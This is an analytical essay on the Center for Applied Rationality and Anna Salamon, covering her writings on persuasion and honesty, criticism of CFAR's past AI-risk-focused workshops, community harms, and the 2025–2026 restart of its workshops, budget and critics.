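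Bob's story shows that someone can leave the exercise reassured and be wrong about what will happen next, but not that the exercise caused the second burnout. Bob might have gone back without it, and the new job might have been a bad one. Salamon had similar stories about other people and topics, but she chose them in hindsight and didn't say how many sessions ended well.

One commenter who had learned the technique was surprised by her account. The commenter remembered instructors warning people to stay open to either answer and to let the non-verbal side express itself in its own way. The commenter had benefited mainly from learning to listen to that side at all, and asked whether Bob was typical.

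Salamon's testimony about why she promoted the technique is better evidence than the anecdote, because it doesn't depend on what happened to Bob. If an instructor chooses an exercise because it makes people worry about AI, their worry afterward is little evidence of how well they reasoned. A fairer test would use questions whose answers will later be known. Participants could write down probabilities before and after a session, and CFAR could later score both sets. If the dialogue pools knowledge, the second set should be more accurate. Salamon didn't describe such a test.

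### Persuasion and honesty

Salamon had begun to work out this diagnosis before the sabbatical. In *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles*, posted in January 2020, she argued that people learn about the world by tinkering with some problems, but learn to hide parts of it from themselves by tinkering with others. A child whittling a stick, for example, learns about wood. But after some months as a maths tutor, Salamon found that she had unconsciously learned to cue her students into acting as if they understood her, which hid from her what they had failed to learn.

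She thought CFAR had done some of both. People arrive at a workshop with habits that protect them from nonsense and rash decisions, such as avoiding ideas that disgust them or doing something because it is their job. These habits can also stop people from thinking about AI or changing careers, so instructors who wanted to help tended to weaken the habits. CFAR's goal factoring class used to teach people to name the outcome they wanted instead of saying "I'm studying because I'm a student". This can free someone from a pointless obligation but also leave them less protected against persuasive strangers. Salamon guessed that the amount of masking at CFAR was "strategically significant" but not "utterly overwhelming".

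*"PR" is corrosive; "reputation" is not* (2021) is about how organisations present themselves. Salamon argued that someone who defends a reputation has a fixed standard in mind, such as always paying debts, and tries to be known for keeping it. Someone who manages PR tries to predict which words will upset people and avoid them, and tends to communicate very little. The two are harder to separate than she suggested. One of her examples of defending honour is a gentleman of 1800 fighting a duel, but the standard he followed was unwritten, so he too had to guess what other people would think of him.

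In *Narrative Syncing* (2022), Salamon tried to explain a conversation that kept going wrong at the AI workshops. A participant she called Alec, a composite of several real people, would ask which careers would help with AI risk. He got frustrated if she said that she wasn't sure and that no ready-made career was guaranteed to help. If she told him to study machine learning and apply to AI safety organisations, he was satisfied, but she felt vaguely dirty.

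She later decided that Alec had been asking which careers would make the group accept him as a real member. She uses the term "narrative syncing" for statements meant mainly to settle how a group talks or behaves, such as "we don't shout around here". These are useful, but they cause trouble when people mistake them for information. Alec might mistake a membership rule for a forecast about which work will help, and anyone who doubts the forecast may keep quiet for fear of seeming disloyal. Salamon wished she had told him that the group had no approved answer and offered her own view as one that might change. That would have been a good reply even if Alec only wanted careers advice.

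By the time of *Believing In* (2024), Salamon had more sympathy for statements that are not predictions. At an early CFAR test session, she had asked volunteers to write down something they believed, and they wrote things like "the environment" and "kindness". She had taken this as a sign of how badly people reason, but now thought they were doing something sensible. She compared a belief to a bet on an outcome that the belief doesn't affect, and "believing in" something to backing a Kickstarter project, which helps bring the result about. A baker can believe in a new bakery, and put years of work into it, while accepting that it may well fail.

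Salamon proposed distinguishing this from deception by asking whether a statement would still have its intended effect if listeners could see the process that produced it. A baker who hides poor sales from an investor fails this test, while one who shows the figures and asks for help anyway passes. The test is similar to CFAR's 2016 promise and is just as hard for outsiders to apply.

### Doing things "to" guests

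Salamon wrote in *What's going on at CFAR?* (December 2025) that her main complaint about the old workshops was that staff had tried to do something "to" the guests. She had been scared about AI all the time, and had come to the workshops partly to make progress on it. She thought the guests most worth attention and a second invitation were those who might do good AI safety work or were likely to donate, organise alumni or spread the community's ideas. She was too tired to take much interest in people who were good at making things or had an unfamiliar way of doing research. She thought she and other leaders had passed this narrow taste on to the alumni.

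Many guests came to CFAR to be made more rational, often so that they could be better effective altruists, and staff wanted them there for much the same reason. All teaching changes people to some extent, but Salamon objected that the influence had run mostly one way and that staff had claimed more authority than they deserved. Her current rule is to work hard to affect people only if she can work equally hard to listen to them and let them change her.

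In the same post, she disclosed that CFAR was considering the contentious step of bringing Valentine Smith, one of its founders, back onto the workshop staff. Seven years earlier, CFAR had announced that Smith would have no staff or volunteer role but would remain a welcome member of the alumni community. Salamon thought a fundraiser was an honourable place to announce this, because readers who objected could decline to donate.

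### Replies to the 2022 post

Several readers of *Comment reply* thought CFAR had done better than Salamon suggested. One, who knew the European workshops, worried that people would remember the post as "how CFAR failed", and praised the workshops for their balance. The commenter argued that biases can cancel out, so correcting only one may do harm. For example, someone who cares too little about distant rewards might start a worthwhile ten-month project only because they expect it to take five. If they learned to plan accurately but still undervalued distant rewards, they would not take on the project.

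Salamon agreed that CFAR had accomplished real things. She said people at workshops often "woke up" and became more able to reflect and choose, for at least four days and sometimes for months, and many made friends they would not otherwise have met. She thought CFAR had probably helped effective altruists feel that they were allowed hobbies and feelings. She thought it had probably also helped them keep caring about true beliefs, though she wasn't sure whether its effect there was good or bad. She still valued some of its classes, including goal factoring, double crux and "focused grit", in which people spend five timed minutes trying to solve a problem before calling it impossible.

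Much of this list rests on how people felt and what staff thought of the classes, which is the kind of evidence she had criticised. The friendships are an exception, because anyone can check years later whether two people are still friends or working together.

A former CFAR employee thought Salamon had focused too much on CFAR's internal workings. The project was so ambitious that it was likely to fail in some way. Few people may have had the right starting qualities, and the training may take ten years to show results. If so, staff who judged techniques by quick progress were bound to be misled, even if their motives were pure.

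The commenter who praised the workshops' balance put some of the blame on the San Francisco Bay Area, arguing that teachers of rationality need fast feedback from reality and that the Bay Area is unusually good at rewarding persuasion and the pursuit of influence. Salamon agreed that this had a big effect. But the commenter also thought AI safety had even worse feedback than rationality teaching, so moving would have solved only part of the problem. Another reader compared combining the two in one camp to mixing oxygen with hydrogen. Salamon disagreed, saying that work on what intelligence is had sometimes improved CFAR's teaching.

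One commenter assumed that CFAR's mission was to bring rationality to the masses, and thought it had failed by being too weird and inventing too much jargon. Salamon replied that CFAR had mainly wanted to teach small groups who might do a lot of good. She conceded that its name and fundraising posts had given the wrong impression, and that this was not accidental, because people liked CFAR and gave it money when it sounded as if it would do everything. She said she had failed to correct that impression.

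She later added that the earliest plans really were to reach hundreds of thousands of people or more through clubs and schools. By 2012 CFAR had mostly settled on teaching people who would pay for workshops. She had preferred this partly because CFAR would then answer to the people it taught. She admitted the irony that donors worried about AI risk were soon funding it.

Salamon's account of the years when the official program left out AI supports the critics more. She said her concern about AI still shaped her decisions, in ways guests could not have learned from the timetable. It influenced whom she admitted and led her to try to keep control of the organisation. She also wanted the curriculum to include Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on new evidence, because she thought people needed it to follow the argument about AI risk.

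### Harm in the community

Salamon agreed with the reader who prompted the 2022 post that self-help groups easily become cults, and she described one way it can happen. A group comes to believe that certain people can fix members' psychological problems, and that anything in a member's mind that gets in the way of the cause is probably one of those problems. This gives people with power over members a reason to interfere with members' private thoughts. She added that universities and middle-class culture also restrict people's thinking, though she acknowledged that this response might be defensive.

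The subject of AI was itself hard on people. By 2020 Salamon had talked with "small hundreds" of people who were coming to take the prospect of superhuman AI seriously, and she guessed that this change in outlook was often more disruptive than losing a childhood religion. Some could no longer enjoy a day at the beach, or wondered whether buying a hot cocoa meant they didn't care about the world. Some who had avoided the topic for fear of becoming unstable told her CFAR had made them confident enough to face it, though at least one later reported that this confidence had been a mistake.

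In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022), Salamon advised people mostly not to put their lives on hold for AI. Skipping sleep makes sense if a problem will be over in five hours, but not if it will last a year. Sacrificing general abilities makes sense only for someone who knows what to do, like a homeowner who works punishing hours to pay a mortgage. Salamon thought nobody had a good understanding of how to make AI safe, so people would help more by keeping up their health, friendships, hobbies and scientific skills. Her argument relied more on this lack of understanding than on how much time was left, so a shorter timeline alone would not overturn it.

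Salamon wrote in 2025 that many CFAR instructors had very hard times between 2013 and 2020, in ways that reminded some of them of the troubles of travelling bands.

In November 2019, a year after CFAR apologised for the mishandling of allegations against a community member, a small group led by Ziz LaSota protested at a CFAR event in the woods northwest of San Francisco. According to Christopher Beam's *New York Times* article *They Fought Against A.I., Then People Started Dying* (2025), the protesters wore masks and robes and handed out fliers claiming that CFAR and a sister organisation had "betrayed us". Someone wrongly told the police that the protesters had a gun, a SWAT team arrived, and officers arrested the protesters on charges including trespassing. Beam also reported a feeling in the wider community that the two organisations had sped up AI by encouraging many talented people to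 work on it.

The press later called the group the Zizians. By July 2025 LaSota and several others were in jail awaiting trial on various charges, after a series of violent deaths. None of them had been convicted, and LaSota was not charged with carrying out any of the killings.

Salamon told Beam that she met LaSota at an AI safety workshop in 2016, and that on long walks LaSota agonised over whether trying to help with AI might backfire. She had the impression that LaSota's circle had come to the Bay Area hoping to be "main characters" and found that they weren't. She called the belief that AI will either solve every problem or kill everybody "a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics".

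Salamon's 2012 chapter with Muehlhauser had described a similar pair of outcomes. Her remark is not evidence that the danger from AI is small, because a claim can be bad for the people who dwell on it and still be true. The remark doesn't explain the violence either, since many people heard the same claim and harmed nobody. Many members of the community told Beam that people should not judge everyone else's ideas by the group's actions. Ozy Brennan, a writer in the community, recommended "strategic hypocrisy", which means saving for retirement, and having children if you want them, even if you expect the world to end in five years.

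## Restarting the workshops, 2025–2026

CFAR's June 2020 sabbatical turned into five years with few public workshops. The main exception was four free workshops in the Czech Republic in autumn 2022. CFAR told applicants that it wasn't charging partly because the workshops were experimental, and partly because it wanted everyone there to build something together instead of buying a product. One guest, who had understood that the point was to gather data, later asked on LessWrong what CFAR had learned in Prague, but apparently got no answer.

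CFAR announced "We're not dead!" before a three-day mini-workshop in June 2025 at Arbor Summer Camp, a gathering of about 300 people. Half the material was new, and CFAR asked guests to help improve it. In September, CFAR advertised two full-length pilot workshops, one in California from 5 to 9 November and one near Austin, Texas, from 21 to 25 January 2026. Both went ahead. Kingsley and pregreene announced another workshop in *Upcoming CFAR Workshop* on 16 June 2026, to run from 30 September to 4 October in the San Francisco Bay Area.

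Salamon is executive director again. When a reader of *What's going on at CFAR?* asked who was leading the new organisation, she answered, "the buck stops with me".

The workshops are the same length and size as before, but the price now depends on income. People who earn more than $170,000 a year pay $5,000, and those who are under 25 or earn less than $75,000 pay $2,000. The old price of $3,900, set in 2012, is roughly $5,500 in 2025 dollars, so even the top rate is a little cheaper after inflation. Guests can ask for their money back if, two weeks after returning home, they don't think the workshop was worth it.

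CFAR also asked people to call it "a" Center for Applied Rationality, because it no longer wanted to look like the one official home of the subject. Readers complained that this was ungrammatical and would make people ask where the other centers were, and CFAR soon asked for the "a" only when it was convenient. Salamon wanted the change partly because she had felt she had to claim that CFAR was run in the best possible way. Whenever someone publicly suggested an improvement, she thought she had to adopt it, refute it, or stop telling people enough about her plans to criticise them. If CFAR was just one group's experiment, it could admit that a critic might be right and carry on anyway.

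### What changed in the workshops

Most of the changes come from a principle that Salamon calls the main thing she changed her mind about in 2020: "No large costs without a feedback loop grounded in earned knowledge and caring". It means that the people who supply an organisation's time, money or goodwill should have their own reasons to think it will do some good, and should be able to see whether it does. CFAR depends on its staff's energy, its guests' willingness to try things, and money. Previously, many staff worked more than 60 hours a week and made other large sacrifices. Salamon now wants staff to be at least no worse off for working there, without counting far-future benefits that nobody can observe. She accepts that an experiment will occasionally hurt someone, but doesn't want CFAR to depend on such harm. She plans to close CFAR if it can't follow the principle.

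The principle may bring back an old problem. Salamon blamed the old CFAR for keeping classes that guests liked, whether or not the classes worked, and guests who keep going for as long as it feels rewarding are also judging partly by what they enjoy. Waiting two weeks before deciding on a refund helps a little, since some of the excitement will have worn off. But guests would still favor a technique that makes them feel good for a month over one that takes years to help.

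All instructors and curriculum developers now work very part-time. Salamon thinks this is healthier for them, and that people with other sources of income and meaning will find it easier to ask whether CFAR should change course or shut down. The arrangement also costs less, because CFAR pays by the hour and instructors often think about their classes during the rest of the week. Salamon says she hadn't believed Yudkowsky when he recommended part-time work.

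CFAR tells guests to trust their own judgment about which techniques to try. Salamon compares this to learning chess, where players learn much more from losing with moves that looked good to them than with moves copied from a friend, because their opponent shows them what was wrong with their own thinking. She also worries that people who get used to following an instructor's odd mental exercises, on a vague promise of long-term benefits, may later do the same for a cult leader. Some guests arrive wanting experts to tell them what to do, and CFAR now tries to resist this.

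About two thirds of the classes are old ones, including goal factoring, the inner simulator and double crux. The workshops leave out internal double crux. Salamon writes in CFAR's *More details on CFAR's new workshops* that she thinks it is often harmful, and that CFAR stopped teaching it at mainline workshops shortly before the 2020 break.

Most of the new third is about "honoring who-ness". Salamon says she has no technical definition of who-ness, but suggests pride, ego, spark and authorship as other names for it. She introduced it because she thinks a picture of people as bundles of beliefs and goals leaves things out. For example, people often have more energy for a project after someone notices a detail they worked hard on, and useful work often stalls for lack of energy even when there is plenty of time and money. Someone halfway through a game of Go has a set of connected hopes and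 worries, such as whether a corner is safe or a stone was wasted, and loses something if a phone call ends the game. Salamon privately imagines the mind as an economy in which tiny agents form businesses that are good at particular tasks, and recognition for good work keeps those businesses from going bankrupt.

The November workshop had four classes on this theme:

- John Salvatier taught a class on pride.
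- "Who-friending" drew on Dale Carnegie's *How to Win Friends and Influence People*.
- "Patternwork" was about noticing similarities between situations in which a person had reacted oddly strongly.
- A class on question substitution dealt with people's habit of answering an easier question than the one they were asked, such as "is she easy to talk to?" in place of "is she trustworthy?". Guests noticed which easy questions they were using to judge one another, and then checked their judgments by talking.

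The last of these is the easiest to test, because the other person can say that a judgment was wrong. Who-ness is so loosely defined that it would be hard to tell whether a workshop had honoured it. In December 2025, Salamon expected to be able to explain her ideas about who-ness more coherently in about six months.

On the last day, guests spent three and a half hours on Questing. They worked in pairs for about ten minutes at a time. The "hero" chose something to work on, and the "sidekick" helped in whatever way the hero asked. At the old workshops, similar activities had left many guests feeling hurried or attacked. Questing ranked first in the November survey, possibly because the hero was in charge.

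One reader wondered why CFAR had kept the old format instead of trying weekly courses, individual coaching or clearly measurable experiments. Salamon replied that people need about two days to settle in, and that seven days accomplish only a little more than four and a half. She had also once failed to learn Andrew Critch's techniques in several hours of private tutoring, then learned them in an hour by watching him teach a class. These are decent reasons to teach in groups, but they don't explain why CFAR couldn't also run a measurable experiment.

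### Where AI safety fits now

The new CFAR does not try to recruit people to AI safety work or persuade them to support particular AI policies, and it no longer suggests that attending a workshop will help with AI risk. Salamon said that her own motives both do and don't relate to AI safety, and promised a separate post about this. In September she had written that she was no longer in "emergency mode" about AI, and hoped this would make her better at noticing things she wasn't looking for. Her later LessWrong posts cover subjects such as mathematical explanation, evolution and her first two months of playing with language models.

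One former guest said that a CFAR workshop ten years earlier had finally got them to start studying how to contribute to AI capabilities, which they now considered a bad result. They liked CFAR's ideas about thinking, but feared that most ways of making people more effective end up helping the AI researchers who worry least about disaster. Salamon hopes that people who check for themselves whether their work is doing good will be less inclined to help AI companies, but calls this "only a hope".

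A donor raised a different concern, that CFAR had said little about using AI to think. The donor argued that from 2026 on, people would increasingly reason with the help of AI tools, which were already very good at rough numerical estimates and might be able to mediate disagreements. CFAR's published plans contain almost nothing about this, which is a strange gap for an organisation that teaches practical reasoning, though it would be easy to fill.

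### The budget

When CFAR dropped its promise about AI, it lost its best argument to the donors worried about AI risk and the effective altruists who had provided most of its funding before 2020. In 2025 CFAR received $150,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $166,000 from a private donor, according to its fundraising page on Manifund. By December it had about $129,000 left, enough for roughly four months.

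Salamon wrote that CFAR needed about $200,000 in further donations to get comfortably through 2026. These are its main expected costs after income from workshop fees and venue bookings:

| Item | Expected cost in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Four mainline workshops | $130,600 |
| Venue in Bodega Bay, California | $85,000 |
| General administration | $72,000 |
| Curriculum development | $25,000 |
| Total | $312,600 |

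The workshop figure is based on November, when CFAR lost about $28,400. Four such losses come to $113,600. The remaining $17,000 is presumably for Austin, where CFAR had to pay for a venue. If 25 guests came in November, each would have had to pay about $1,140 more for CFAR to break even. CFAR expected a workshop with 25 guests at full price to make a profit, so the problem is that too few people pay full price.

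CFAR put the net cost of the Bodega Bay venue lower than the figure in the table. It expected to spend $285,000 on the venue, mostly on the mortgage, upkeep and taxes, and to earn $200,000 by renting it to other groups, leaving a cost of $85,000. It then subtracted another $35,000 to $65,000 for the benefit of its own use of the venue, giving a net cost of $20,000 to $50,000. This benefit is mostly rent CFAR would otherwise pay elsewhere, so it brings in no money for the mortgage. The November workshop also seems to have taken place at Bodega Bay, in which case its loss already reflects the free venue. Without the subtraction, CFAR would be about $184,000 short after spending the $129,000 it had, which is close to the $200,000 it asked for. Its "basic target" of $125,000 would not have been enough without other money or cuts.

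Salamon later reported on CFAR's Manifund page that the fundraiser had fallen short of its goal, but she didn't give a total. After Austin, the next workshop was the one planned for the end of September, so CFAR would have needed two more in the last three months of the year to reach four. Salamon thought selling the Bodega Bay venue would cover a few years of expenses at CFAR's current size, but CFAR doesn't want to sell it. She says that if CFAR can't cover its costs under the new approach, she will close it rather than go back to the old one.

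### Sabien's warning

The strongest public criticism came from Duncan Sabien, who worked at CFAR from 2015 to 2019, served as its curriculum director and wrote its handbook. In a comment on CFAR's September announcement, he wrote that he would strongly discourage his friends and family from attending. He distrusted the motives, methods and competence of some of the people involved, and did not expect them to reliably take care of guests. In 2022, he had told at least one of them to leave any such project to others.

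Sabien thought participants were vulnerable because they spent several days away from home, reconsidering their goals and habits among instructors with higher status. He said he had seen some staff put other agendas, often undisclosed, ahead of participants' interests. He thought that for more than 95% of participants this had not been a problem, and that the rest were people staff thought they could make use of.

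A reader asked Sabien for details, but he declined, to avoid damaging the community more than necessary. Another commenter, who had worked with Salamon on the AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops, argued that vague accusations were worse for the community, since people could gossip about them for years and nobody could answer them. Sabien replied that he was being as specific as he could.

The same commenter said that those workshops were openly part of MIRI's hiring process, but that about a quarter of the content was Circling, a practice in which a group talks about what its members are feeling in the moment. Staff might spend days in deeply personal conversation with someone and then decide fairly quickly in a meeting to reject them. The commenter admitted that this could feel callous, but knew of no participant whom the staff had exploited or treated badly.

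Salamon rejected Sabien's description. She said that she had always felt a duty of care, and that she generally told guests when her plans for AI safety recruiting affected how she dealt with them. She said her mistakes concerned how groups think together, not basic honesty or kindness toward individuals. This is hard to reconcile with her 2022 account of hiding her ignorance at the AI workshops so that participants would trust MIRI's researchers.

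Salamon conceded that she had harmed people by trying to talk with parts of their minds that weren't prepared for outside pressure. Most of them were not guests at mainline workshops. Many had been desperate to be useful to AI safety, and some had stayed in painful jobs because they thought their lives wouldn't matter otherwise. She also suspected that some guests had suffered damage to their skills or outlook that neither they nor the staff could easily detect. She expected some of this to happen again, though less often.

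Sabien's criticism is difficult to check because he described no particular incident. Happy guests don't refute it, since he expected most people to be fine. If staff mistreated one guest in a hundred, a workshop of 25 would have no mistreated guests about 78% of the time. If they mistreated one in twenty, it would still have none about 28% of the time.

Other readers were concerned about psychosis. One argued that a good rationality workshop should make people less prone to it, and that CFAR should be alarmed by any case. Salamon knew of two full manic or psychotic episodes during or soon after a workshop, among about 1,800 attendances at events of four and a half days or more. One person had taken cannabis they got from another guest. She also knew of one episode in someone CFAR had accepted who had not yet attended. These numbers are too small to show whether the workshops raise the risk,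 and Salamon may not have heard about every case. CFAR now advises people with a history of mania or psychosis not to attend, or at least to talk to their psychiatrist first.

In December, Salamon told potential donors about Sabien's criticism and said that several old friends and colleagues had privately expressed doubts about restarting. A large majority of the people she heard from were enthusiastic, including two former instructors who said so publicly. She had panicked at public criticism in the past because she thought many staff would lose heart, but she now wanted to show that CFAR could work on something some people opposed.

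Salamon also discussed the possible return of Valentine Smith. She wrote that she and others had worked closely with Smith for two years at LARC/Bramble, a CFAR spin-off, and that she had found it "comfortable, wholesome, and generative". She noted one possible difficulty: CFAR wanted its instructors to rely less on charisma, and Smith's usual way of talking had more of it than CFAR was aiming for. She also thought it would help to have another person who had seen the old CFAR's failures.

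### What the pilots showed

CFAR reported that the November workshop "went quite well". Salamon felt relaxed around the guests, heard more remarks than usual about how friendly rationalists were in person, and saw instructors enjoy reading the exit surveys. She had hesitated for years to run workshops because she wasn't sure staff could stop trying to do things "to" guests, but she now marked this problem as apparently solved.

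She also reported that the instructor Jack Carroll had liked the participants for the first time instead of feeling at war with them. When a reader found this sad, Carroll explained that "at war" was an exaggeration. He had mostly liked earlier guests, but had felt pressure to represent CFAR and its skills, and had hidden outside class as much as he could. In November he no longer felt he was selling anything, which he partly credited to being less socially anxious.

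This is reasonable evidence that the workshop was more pleasant to run. It is weaker evidence about how guests experienced it, because the staff chose which survey results to report, and it is almost no evidence about whether anyone reasons better. The reviews on CFAR's website come from workshops before 2020.

CFAR is more cautious in its list of remaining problems. Some staff thought the old workshops had helped people have quick insights but had made it harder, or at least no easier, to exercise, learn slowly from textbooks or be content in a steady job. Two readers disputed the part about exercise, and one said they had exercised substantially more after CFAR. Guests also often "wake up" and notice, for example, that they hate ironing and could pay someone else to do it, but neither they nor the staff can say which parts of the workshop caused this or whether it has bad side effects.

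Salamon doesn't think the workshops are just fun parties, because she and a former colleague had noticed a particular kind of persistence in alumni months or years later. For example, most people whose lawnmower breaks when the shops are closed decide they can't mow the lawn. CFAR alumni may also decide not to bother, but they usually realise they could phone some gardeners and offer to rent a mower. The effect is plausible, but people who sign up for a rationality workshop may already have been like that.

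She had also asked readers how to give guests more contact with reality while they experiment with their own minds. She admired how people at the Burning Man festival have to repair complicated electronics in the desert, where they can tell whether a sculpture works. One reader suggested woodcarving or pottery. Another proposed data puzzles with known answers, but Salamon worried that laptops would distract people from the workshop.

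A reader who had worked on a survey of the LessWrong community proposed a way to measure the results. Several organisations, including some that don't teach rationality, would ask their members the same questions so that each group could be compared with the others. For one question, half the people would estimate the chance that Russia and Ukraine will still be at war in 2026, and the other half would estimate the chance that they will still be at war and Vladimir Putin will be dead. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, so if the second half gave a higher estimate on average, the group would probably be making a basic error. The reader asked which questions CFAR expected its alumni to do better on than other people.
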